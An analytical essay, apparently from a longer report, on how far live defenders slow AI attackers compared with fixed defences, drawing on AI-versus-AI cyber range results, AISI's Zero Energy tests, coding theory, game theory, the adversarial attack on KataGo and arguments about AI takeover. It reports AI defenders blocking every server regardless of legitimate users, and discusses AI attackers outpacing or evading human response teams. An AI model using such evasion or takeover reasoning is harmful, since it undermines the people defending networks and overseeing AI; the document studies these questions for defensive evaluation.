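Even a badly placed defender usually delayed the attacker. On the large network, the first flag took the attacker 22 minutes without a defender and between 23 and 51 minutes with one. In a one-hour session, an attacker who is delayed long enough can't be distinguished from one who is defeated.

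When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured no flags, down from 6 in one case and 20 in another. One defender controlling all 30 machines cost as little as $1.31 to run.

### What the defenders did first

Most of this protection came from hardening, or closing weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The alias2-mini defenders finished hardening in 3 to 5 minutes and the Opus defenders in 4 to 15. Without a defender, the attacker needed more than 20 minutes to reach its first flag. The defenders had therefore finished most of their work before the attacker would have reached a flag, and they would presumably have done the same work against any other attacker.

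That makes the result hard to count as strategic friction. The defenders changed the network after the attack began, but they didn't need to learn anything from the attack, so the nearest category is fixed defence. The researchers compared only defended networks with undefended ones. To separate the effect of hardening the machines from the effect of responding to the attacker, they would have needed a third kind of session, in which the defender hardens the machines and then stops. If the attacker still took no flags, responding would have added nothing.

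On the large network, the defenders also went much further than a company could. They set the firewalls to refuse incoming connections by default, which made every server unreachable. The researchers scored the defenders only on flags, so the defenders lost no points for blocking legitimate users and would have received the same score for switching off all 30 machines.

The defenders also had the advantage of administrator access, while the attacker had to discover the network as it went along. This is partly realistic, since real defenders usually know their own networks better than an intruder does. The researchers had told the attacker to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but it still set off large numbers of alerts, and they say their results probably overestimate how well defenders detect attacks.

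Alias Robotics, the company behind the study, has an interest in the outcome. It makes alias2-mini, and its *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* uses the same results to promote the model to defence ministries and investors. The study reports the model's failures in detail, but its summary is less careful. It says that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, although 4 flags out of 6 is 67%. The published figures also seem to come from single sessions, but the researchers say that defenders vary too much between runs to be judged on one.

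### Longer attacks

The same study includes two networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments and some of whose staff co-wrote the study. One network imitated a technology company, and the other imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency, each with its own defences. The sessions had no time limit, and the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, which was again Opus 4.6.

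| Network | Defender | Length of session | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company (13 machines) | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 |
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Two organisations (15 machines) | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 |
| Two organisations | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 |
| Two organisations | None | 10 h 5 min | 3 |
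| Two organisations | None | 22 h 18 min | 16, including one outside the original 15 |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

On the company network, the Opus defender slowed the attack but lost. It changed the passwords of every account in the central directory and blocked the attacker's address after thousands of failed logins. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring system, which had been recording the defender's commands. The attacker got into that system, found a new administrator password in the recorded commands and used it to take over the directory. A defender's response can therefore reduce an attacker's friction as well as add to it.

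The researchers say that this defender tripled the time the attack took and cut the number of machines lost from 11 to 6. Both figures compare one defended session with the more successful of two undefended attacks. In the other undefended session, several workstations crashed and the attacker also ended up with 6 machines, so by that count a technical fault limited the attack as much as the defender did.

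The Opus defender on the two-organisation network provides the study's clearest example of strategic friction. It noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in by disguising its address and using a remote-access tool, but failed each time. Firewall rules that the defender had added during its head start, before the attack began, helped keep the attacker out.

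The study describes this as a fall from 16 machines to none, but taking the 16 required about 48 hours of work, while the defended session lasted less than seven. Two undefended sessions, one of about four hours and one of about ten, took 3 machines each. An attacker with seven hours and no opponent would therefore probably have taken a few machines, so the defender made a much smaller difference than the fall from 16 to none suggests.

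When alias2-mini defended the same network, the attacker again took no machines, but the defender contributed almost nothing. It put its firewall rules on its own computer and monitored an inactive part of the network. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins stopped the attack. The same defences were in place during the four-hour session without a defender, when the attacker took three machines, so the difference between the sessions may be due to chance.

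Long sessions also exposed a weakness in the attacker. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so after about eight hours the software around it began to summarise the earlier part of the session. The summaries left out passwords and network details, and the attacker repeated work it had already done. Even if a defender only delays this kind of attacker, the longer session makes it more likely to lose information it has gathered.

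### When the connection drops

The researchers had first tried their attacker without a defender on Dante, a training network of 15 machines and 27 flags run by the company Hack The Box. Claude Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, made ten runs as a single agent. Eight runs ended with one flag or none because the connection to the network dropped or a tool stopped responding. The best run collected 8 flags.

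Technical friction was by far the largest obstacle in these ten runs, and most of it was unrelated to the model's skill at breaking into computers. At the rate seen here, an attacker would need five attempts on average to get one that ran to the end. An attacker whom nobody is watching can make that many attempts, and the researchers could report their best run.

The 80% rate comes from one model on one remote platform, and the same model completed a smaller Hack The Box network in 77 minutes, so we shouldn't treat the rate as typical. Opus 4.6 also reached 14 flags on Dante in an eight-hour session. If its connection had failed as often, we would have missed much of that improvement.

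### Defenders who have to keep the service running

Securing a network is of little use to its owner if nobody can then use it, and an earlier contest took this into account. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. The teams received identical machines with security flaws. On each team, one agent tried to fix the flaws while another attacked the opposing team's machine. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

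| What counts as success | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| The attacking agent got into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| The defending agent fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| It fixed a flaw and the service stayed fully available | 23.9% |
| It fixed a flaw, the service stayed fully available and no opponent got in | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers under the loosest definition of success, a statistically significant difference. When success also required keeping the service running, defenders no longer had a lead. Of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw, 14 had lost some service availability by the end of the match.

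Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between attackers and defenders on the two stricter definitions, but this doesn't show that the sides are equal. With only 46 teams, the attackers' 28.3% and the defenders' 23.9% are consistent with anything from a lead of roughly 14 percentage points for the defenders to one of 22 points for the attackers. The two rates also measure different things, since a team can fix one flaw and still let an intruder in through another. Some machines also stayed safe only because the attacking agent wasn't good enough to get in.

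Of the 23 matches, 12 were draws, mostly because neither team captured a flag and both kept their services running. Only 3 of the other 11 were won by capturing flags. Teams could earn points only for flags and for keeping services available, so a difference in availability decided the remaining 8. An attacker can also cause an outage, so these 8 results don't rule out the opponent as the cause.

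*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* goes further by penalizing every disruption. Jakob Nyberg and colleagues built a network of 37 machines and had an automated tool attack it for two hours, about as long as the tool needed to reach its goals when unopposed. Simulated employees kept working during the attack, which set off some false alarms. The defender could shut down a machine or disconnect it from the network, and either action counted against the defender, as did any damage from the attack.

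A simple rule-based defender responded to every alarm. It blocked the attacker well but also shut down many machines that were in no danger. Defenders that had learned from simulated attacks did better overall, and one of them consistently beat the simple rule. Five people with experience of reading security logs did best overall, because they were better at recognising false alarms. The group was small, though, and the attack tool was far less inventive than a current AI model. Neither side could affect the monitoring systems, so the defenders could not make the mistake that defeated the Opus defender on the company network.

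Real organisations also worry about breaking their own systems. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, argues in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that this risk keeps defenders from using AI as freely as attackers do. The NCSC advises them to automate the least risky actions first, which often means having the AI advise a person. A defender who follows this advice is unlikely to cut off 30 servers within minutes, so strategic friction may come later and be milder on a real network than in the tests where attackers took nothing.

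### Better attackers on the same network

Researchers at AISI have mostly kept the network fixed and changed the attacker. Their range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

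The increase from 3 to 6 completions in 10 attempts is weak evidence of progress. If two equally capable models completed nine of 20 attempts between them, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 37% of the time. The later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of progress because no earlier model had completed that range.

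These networks had few defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI concluded Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security, and recommended ordinary precautions such as regular updates and strict control over who can log in. That left open whether the precautions would be enough.

AISI's next results were discouraging on this point. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated network that experts designed to be secure, with no way through deliberately left open. The fictional company does commercially sensitive research. It has separate account systems for its corporate, management and research divisions, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on its machines that automatically blocks suspicious activity. An attacking agent starts without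 a login and has to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the agents received only this goal.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

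AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The fixed defences stopped one model in every run but never stopped its successors, and that change is too large to be luck. A model with a 78% success rate would complete twelve runs in a row only about once in twenty tries, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher than 78%.

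Much of the work in these runs went into overcoming technical friction. AISI observed the Astra models forming hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. Monte lists faulty tools and complexity among the frictions attackers face, and here more capable models overcame both. The medium itself caused little trouble. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs. AISI excluded that run from the success rate, which would otherwise be 11 of 12.

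### Reasons for caution about Zero Energy

A router fault, which AISI had not intended, let the agents reach protected internal services directly, without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. AISI therefore treats the test as an attack by someone already inside the network. The fault probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. But because of the fault, the Astra results provide little evidence about breaking in from outside.

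AISI had also disabled the safeguards that make the public versions of these models refuse such work. Some Windows password protections were off because they didn't run well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the updates released since September 2026. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Most companies depend on the cloud, so even a model that attacked Zero Energy perfectly might face unfamiliar problems elsewhere.

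Other differences make the test harder than a real attack. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which tend to accumulate old, unmaintained systems. AISI thinks a larger budget, better software around the model or human guidance could improve the results further.

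Another test of the same model had less dramatic results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security evaluation company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened one. Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's agents had the advantage of starting inside. Until somebody runs both tests under the same conditions, we can't say how good a fixed defence has to be to stop this generation of models.

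### The strongest attackers against a live team

The grid shows the results, with the attacking models in rough order of capability. A dash marks a combination that the tests described here didn't cover.

| Attacker | Little protection | Good fixed defences, nobody responding | A defender who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 6 and 20 of 30 flags | 3 to 16 machines on the two-organisation network, mostly more in longer sessions | From nothing to 11 of 13 machines, depending on the defender and the network |
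| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | Zero Energy: no successes | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | – | Zero Energy: all 23 completed runs | Zero Energy had no such defender |

The two-organisation network is in the middle column because it had strong passwords and login limits, but it also had weaknesses, such as a password that several machines shared. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol took different tests, so their order in the table is uncertain.

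The last cell matters most for comparing technical with strategic friction. On Zero Energy, nobody read the alerts, changed a password or disconnected a machine. Haigh says the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. They also don't show whether such a team would stop one. AISI lists avoiding or outpacing a responding team among the barriers an attacker would still face, along with getting into the network and past the models' safeguards.

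The rest of the table isn't enough to predict how the Astra models would do against a live defender. Opus 4.6 took nothing from some networks with a live defender, and the Astra models took everything from a network without one, but nobody has shown that a defender would reduce the Astra models' success by the same proportion as Opus 4.6's. An attacker that makes fewer mistakes may also give a defender fewer chances to stop it.

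Speed could help an attacker even if it gets no better at hiding. Suppose that a response team has a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour of an attack. The chance of finishing unnoticed would then be

0.95^42.6 ≈ 0.11 for GPT-6 Astra's median run

0.95^15.4 ≈ 0.45 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run

0.95^5.3 ≈ 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run

The 5% is made up, and a noisy attacker might raise it a lot. In the tests with AI defenders, those that noticed Opus 4.6 at all took between about 20 minutes and two hours. Defenders that fast would have noticed even the fastest run on Zero Energy well before it ended. Mandiant gives a median of 14 days for noticing real intrusions, and nearly every run would have finished before then. Noticing an attack also doesn't guarantee stopping it, since the Opus defender on the company network noticed the attack after about two hours and still lost.

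Irregular has published one of the few measurements of whether newer models are getting better at hiding. On small tasks that each test a single skill, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of those on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion tasks. If attackers need evasion against people who are watching, the newer model has improved a lot against fixed targets but very little against opponents.

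We would expect that pattern if strategic friction is harder to remove, but it comes from one company's comparison of two models. The evasion tasks may involve automatic detection rather than people, in which case they test another kind of fixed defence. We also can't infer from a flat score on short tasks how a model would behave over fifteen hours, with time to study what sets off an alarm.

The missing test has a few partial substitutes. Anthropic has entered Claude in competitions that last several days, and in some of them the roles are reversed, with Claude defending a network against human attackers who adapt to what it does. In AISI's July 2026 incident, people did stop AI agents that were attacking real targets, but they controlled the computers the agents were running on, which a victim's response team would not.

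A proper test would give the same attacker the same network under at least three conditions: fixed defences only, a defender who hardens the machines and then stops, and a defender who keeps responding. Each condition would need several runs, because single sessions have varied so much, and the test would have to count the disruption that defenders cause. A successful run by the attacker would cost $168, much less than a human team on duty for 15 hours at a time. Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the barriers inside the network for the next version of Zero Energy, and to test attacks from outside the network as well as from within. That should show how much the router fault helped the Astra models, but measuring strategic friction would still require a defender.

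## Does more intelligence help less against an opponent?

The strongest AI models have not been tested against a live security team, so the evidence is indirect. Mathematicians have compared facing an opponent with facing chance in some simple settings, and contests between people and machines suggest how much a large advantage in skill helps against a player who adapts.

### Random errors and chosen errors

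Coding theory is the study of how to send messages reliably over an unreliable channel. Suppose a channel carries a long string of bits (zeros and ones) and flips 10% of them at random. The sender has to add redundant bits so that the receiver can work out the original message. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the highest rate at which messages can get through reliably, counted in message bits per transmitted bit, is

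1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and p is the share of bits that the channel flips. For p = 0.1, this rate is about 0.53.

Now suppose an opponent reads the whole transmission and then chooses which 10% of the bits to flip. A simple code shows how much worse this is than random flips. The sender repeats each of ten bits three times, and the receiver takes a majority vote within each group of three. One flip in a group does no harm, but two flips corrupt the bit. If the channel flips 3 of the 30 bits at random, at least two of them fall in the same group about 20% of the time, whereas the opponent can make this happen every time.

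Better codes exist, but the opponent limits them too. If the receiver must recover every message whatever the opponent does, the best possible rate when 10% of the bits are flipped is between about 0.28 and 0.47, though the exact figure is unknown. When 30% are flipped, the best rate is 0.12 against random flips and zero against the opponent.

The zero follows from a counting argument. When up to 30% of a transmission's bits may change, the receiver can tell two transmissions apart only if they differ in more than 60% of their positions. Take any five transmissions and look at one position. The most even split is three with one value and two with the other, so at most 6 of the 10 possible pairs differ there. The average pair therefore differs in at most 60% of positions, so at least one pair is too similar to tell apart. This limits the sender to four possible messages, however long each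 transmission is.

A cleverer code alone can't get the sender past this limit, but a secret shared with the receiver removes it. In the small example, they could agree on a secret order for the 30 bits and a secret pattern that disguises which are zeros and which are ones. The opponent still sees every bit but no longer knows which ones belong together, so the attack succeeds only 20% of the time, the same rate as chance. *Scrambling adversarial errors using few random bits* uses this kind of shuffling to make codes designed for random errors work against errors an opponent chooses. *Private codes or Succinct random codes that are (almost) perfect* (Langberg, 2004) showed that the secret's length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the transmission's length to restore the full rate achievable with random errors.

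The opponent's abilities matter as well as the sender's, because these limits also assume that the opponent has unlimited computing power. Micali, Peikert and colleagues showed that if her computing power is limited, cryptography lets the receiver correct any share of flipped bits below one half, without sharing a secret with the sender.

The comparison supports the idea that opponents do more damage than chance, because the number of flipped bits is the same in both cases. But it compares only the best possible results, so it doesn't measure how much a mediocre designer would gain by becoming a better one, which could be a lot in either case. Real defenders also rarely see everything an intruder does before they have to act.

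Learning programs show a similar gap. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary chose moves to take away from programs that had learned small card games by playing against themselves. The adversary's advantage over random removal was 2.2-fold in a simplified poker game with 50 states and 4.8-fold in a version with 5,531. More training didn't help the programs recover. Opposition may therefore get worse, relative to accidents, as tasks become more complex. However, these programs were far simpler than current AI agents, and an opponent who can remove a player's options is unusually powerful.

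### A defender with dice

Game theory gives a more direct reason to think intelligence has limits against an opponent. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the minimax value is the average result each side can guarantee itself no matter how well the other plays.

Suppose an attack has five stages. At each stage the attacker picks one of 10 routes, and a defender can watch 3 of them. If she picks her three at random, every route has a 70% chance of being free, so no choice he makes can do better than 70%. If he also picks at random, nothing she does can push him below 70%. The minimax value of a stage is therefore 70%, and his chance of getting through all five is

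0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

The defender can hold an attacker of unlimited intelligence to 17% by using a random number generator, so she doesn't have to be clever.

Suppose instead that the attacker has no opponent, but 3 of the 10 routes are out of order. He may try a broken one at first, but once he finds a route that works, he can use it at every stage. A more capable attacker would find it sooner. What he learns remains useful because the same routes stay broken, whereas knowing where a defender looked last time doesn't help him predict where she will look next.

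### How a clever attacker gets past 17%

The cap depends on the defender choosing at random. People who try to be random often avoid repeating themselves, so suppose she never watches the same route twice in a row. An attacker who has noticed this habit, and who can find out after each stage which routes she watched, takes one of those routes at the next stage. Only the first stage is then risky, so his chance of completing the attack rises from 17% to 70%.

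He can also change the game. If he finds 20 more routes and the defender can still watch only three, each stage succeeds 90% of the time:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

That assumes the defender knows about the new routes. If she doesn't, the attacker can use them safely until she finds out. Discovering a route is largely a technical problem, and the Astra models solved such problems on Zero Energy, where experts had not deliberately left a way through. Skill also lowers the attacker's risk of detection when it prevents mistakes that would alert the defender.

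The defender can undo the attacker's gain. If she watches 9 of the 30 routes, his chance of success returns to 70% a stage and 17% overall, and if she closes the 20 new ones, he is back where he started. The mathematical limit is therefore firm only for a fixed set of options. We can't use it to work out how many options a much more intelligent attacker would find, or how quickly the defender would catch up.

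### Chess and poker

In complicated games, the minimax value is hardly a practical limit, because nobody knows how to play perfectly. Go, for example, has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that every Go program must therefore have weaknesses, although they may be hard to find. These weaknesses leave plenty of room for a more skilful player to win.

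Chess is the best-known example. Fortune (2018) recalls that the world champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. The gap has since become very large. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest rating any human has reached as 2882 and the ratings of the best programs as above 3600. These are Elo ratings, which predict a player's average score from the difference d between the player's rating and the opponent's:

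expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A human rated 718 points below a program would score about 1.6 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. The figure is rough because programs are rated mostly on games against each other. Grandmasters watch, respond and learn, as strategic opponents do, but this didn't stop programs from beating them.

Poker is closer to the routes example, since players hide their cards and good players vary their choices at random. Wang and colleagues mention a training method, counterfactual regret minimisation, that has produced a program able to beat professionals. The program plays against itself, calculates how much better each alternative would have done at every decision, and then chooses the better alternatives more often. In a two-player game, its average strategy approaches one that guarantees the minimax value. Two perfect poker players who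 took turns in each seat would break even in the long run, so such a program makes its money from other people's mistakes, without needing to work out what any particular opponent is thinking.

Both games suit machines in ways that online operations may not. The rules are fixed, and a program can practise millions of times without risk. An attacker can practise on a copy of common software but usually can't rehearse against the people who will respond to him.

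### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

Go provides the best evidence for the other side. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it.

The adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It couldn't see the copy's internal settings, but it could run the copy on any position and use the output to plan ahead. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

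A new adversary, trained the same way against the patched version, led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture. KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, well above the level needed to beat the best humans, the original KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

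Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Even amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

David Wu, who created KataGo, wrote under the name lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that people had first noticed the weakness around 2020 or 2021 and that he had found it in several programs. Exploiting it became a reliable way to win only with an adversary trained for the purpose.

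### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's training included practice positions with ring-shaped groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo over nine rounds. The other was a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness.

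| Defence | Result against the older attacks | Result against a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, network of May 2023 | The original adversary won none of 50 games at 32 visits | The attack won 47% at 4,096 visits |
| More practice positions, network of December 2023 | The original adversary never won | One attack won 65% at 4,096 visits, and a different kind won 91% at 512 |
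| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Earlier adversaries won only a few percent of games | One attack won 42% at 65,536 visits, and another won 81% at 512 but 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | The original adversary won 2.5% at 512 visits | The attack won 78% at 65,536 visits |

In every row, the defended program did well against an opponent that didn't change and much worse against one that had learned from the new defence. The defences still helped somewhat by making new attacks harder to train and, in some cases, less effective when the defended program looked further ahead.

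In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained that the weakness persists because KataGo gets too little practice with ring-shaped groups to learn the general principle. These groups vary in size, surroundings and many other ways, and they rarely occur when KataGo plays against itself. Each adversary finds one or two of the many remaining gaps and stops searching. Human players find most of these positions easy to defend once someone has explained the trick.

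In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that combines both types. It cut the attack's measured probability of success from 70% to 24%. They calculated this from 24 games the original adversary played, so it is evidence of resistance to a known attack. The table suggests that such resistance may not last once somebody trains a new adversary.

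The most recent official KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024. By then, KataGo's developer had added examples of two newer attacks to its training, but another retrained adversary still won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits. KataGo has continued to train since, so this result may not apply to the current version.

It isn't clear what these results imply about intelligence and opponents. KataGo's great skill gave it little protection against an adversary that studied it. But KataGo was a fixed target, since it learned nothing during or between games. An attacker could query it as often as he liked without anyone noticing, much as he could study a firewall whose rules don't change. The adversary had the advantage because it could learn and KataGo couldn't. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still looking for a weakness,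 which would make KataGo a strategic opponent in the sense used here.

### Two stones and nine stones

People can still beat KataGo without this trick if they have a head start. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a series against it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. Some analysts had suggested that a human might need as many as six stones (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Shin had spent months studying KataGo. He lost the first game, making a serious mistake after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Before the series, he said it was currently impossible to beat AI in an even game.

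Three games are not much evidence, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently on these terms. But the result suggests that a moderate advantage in resources can make up for a large disadvantage in skill. Specific knowledge of an opponent can help even more. In Wang and colleagues' study, Pelrine beat an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

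Defenders of a network usually start with an advantage, like a Go player given handicap stones. They own the machines, can disconnect them, and can call on banks or courts. An intruder who understands software much better still has to overcome those advantages. But if he knows of a weakness that they don't, their advantages may not help them much, as when Pelrine beat a stronger Go program by exploiting a weakness in its play.

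### What writers on AI risk expect

Writers who worry about a conflict between people and AI systems have argued about the same question on a larger scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks opposition would be hopeless. In a 2023 article for Time magazine, he compared a human fight against a much more intelligent AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against a leading program, and to the 11th century fighting the 21st. The chess program wins by choosing better among moves that both players know, while a modern army would win largely because it has options its enemy has never heard of. We can't tell from either comparison how many such options remain for an AI to discover.

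Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems with roughly human skills would threaten civilisation if they wanted to take power and were about as numerous as people. On this view, a large number of capable agents can make up for the lack of superior intelligence. In the example with the routes, if a thousand attackers each had an independent 17% chance, some would almost certainly get through. A defender who learned from the early attempts would reduce the later attackers' chances, as a fraud team does.

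Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, including hacking. But they think that better reasoning brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy, because the results depend on many people whose behaviour is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one for the next few days, but its advantage disappears further ahead. They argue that the same is true of long-term planning in business or politics.

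The evidence cited is Swedish men's scores on tests the army gave them. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above it and earned a third as much as the executives. This suggests that leading a large company takes more than the ability to process information. It is weak evidence about AI, because the differences between these men are small compared with the difference between a person and a much more capable machine.

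Much of the unpredictability Barak and Edelman describe is incidental friction, which comes from people acting for their own reasons, so their argument also isn't mainly about opponents. If they are right, a very intelligent agent could find incidental friction almost as hard to remove as strategic friction, at least in plans that last for years, though the world has much less time to change during a 15-hour break-in. A reader of the essay objected that an AI would need only one long-term strategy to work, even if most failed.

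Barak and Edelman say that an AI's opponents would be people who also had AI tools, for example to find and close security holes. They ask us to imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company that AI runs entirely. They doubt that the AI-run company would have a large advantage.

Chess is mixed evidence for this. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since much stronger programs appeared, presumably because the person would no longer add anything. If security goes the same way, AI tools could still protect a network, but the people directing them might contribute little or even slow them down.

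In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people have always gained power by using technology, and that we should compare a future AI with people who have AI, not with people today. They also expect that better tools for finding software flaws will help defenders, who can use them before attackers do. That depends on defenders running the tools and installing the fixes, which the NHS organisations hit by WannaCry had not done.

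### The gap between the two sides

These writers disagree partly because "more intelligence" can mean greater capability in absolute terms or relative to an opponent. Only absolute capability matters when an agent faces a software bug, because the bug doesn't get harder as the agent improves. Success against an opponent depends on the gap in capability between the two.

The difference is easier to see if we apply the Elo formula, very loosely, to both kinds of friction. Suppose an agent solves a difficult technical problem half the time and beats a defender half the time, and its rating then rises by 400 points.

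| What happens on the other side | Gap in points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The technical problem stays the same | 400 | 91% |
| The defender stays the same | 400 | 91% |
| The defender gains 300 points | 100 | 64% |
| The defender gains 400 points | 0 | 50% |

The ratings are invented, and no one has shown that break-ins follow this formula. But the second row shows that an opponent who doesn't improve gives no more lasting protection than a bug. Intelligence helps less against opponents only to the extent that they keep up or can use tactics, such as random choice, that work against someone of any ability.

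Opponents often keep up because both sides can learn from the same technology. Go professionals have trained with AI for a decade. The Korea Times reports that Park Jung-sang, a commentator on Shin's match, said a human would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap without that training. On cyber ranges, AI defenders have sometimes stopped an AI attacker completely, even when both used the same model.

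However, an attacker and a defender with access to the same model may not gain equally from it. The defender has to protect every route and keep the service running, while the attacker needs only one way in and may not care what breaks. But the defender can also repair a flaw before the attacker gets to use it. Timing also matters, because an attacker who gets a new model six months before the defender has the 91% success rate for those six months, even if the two sides are equal again afterwards.
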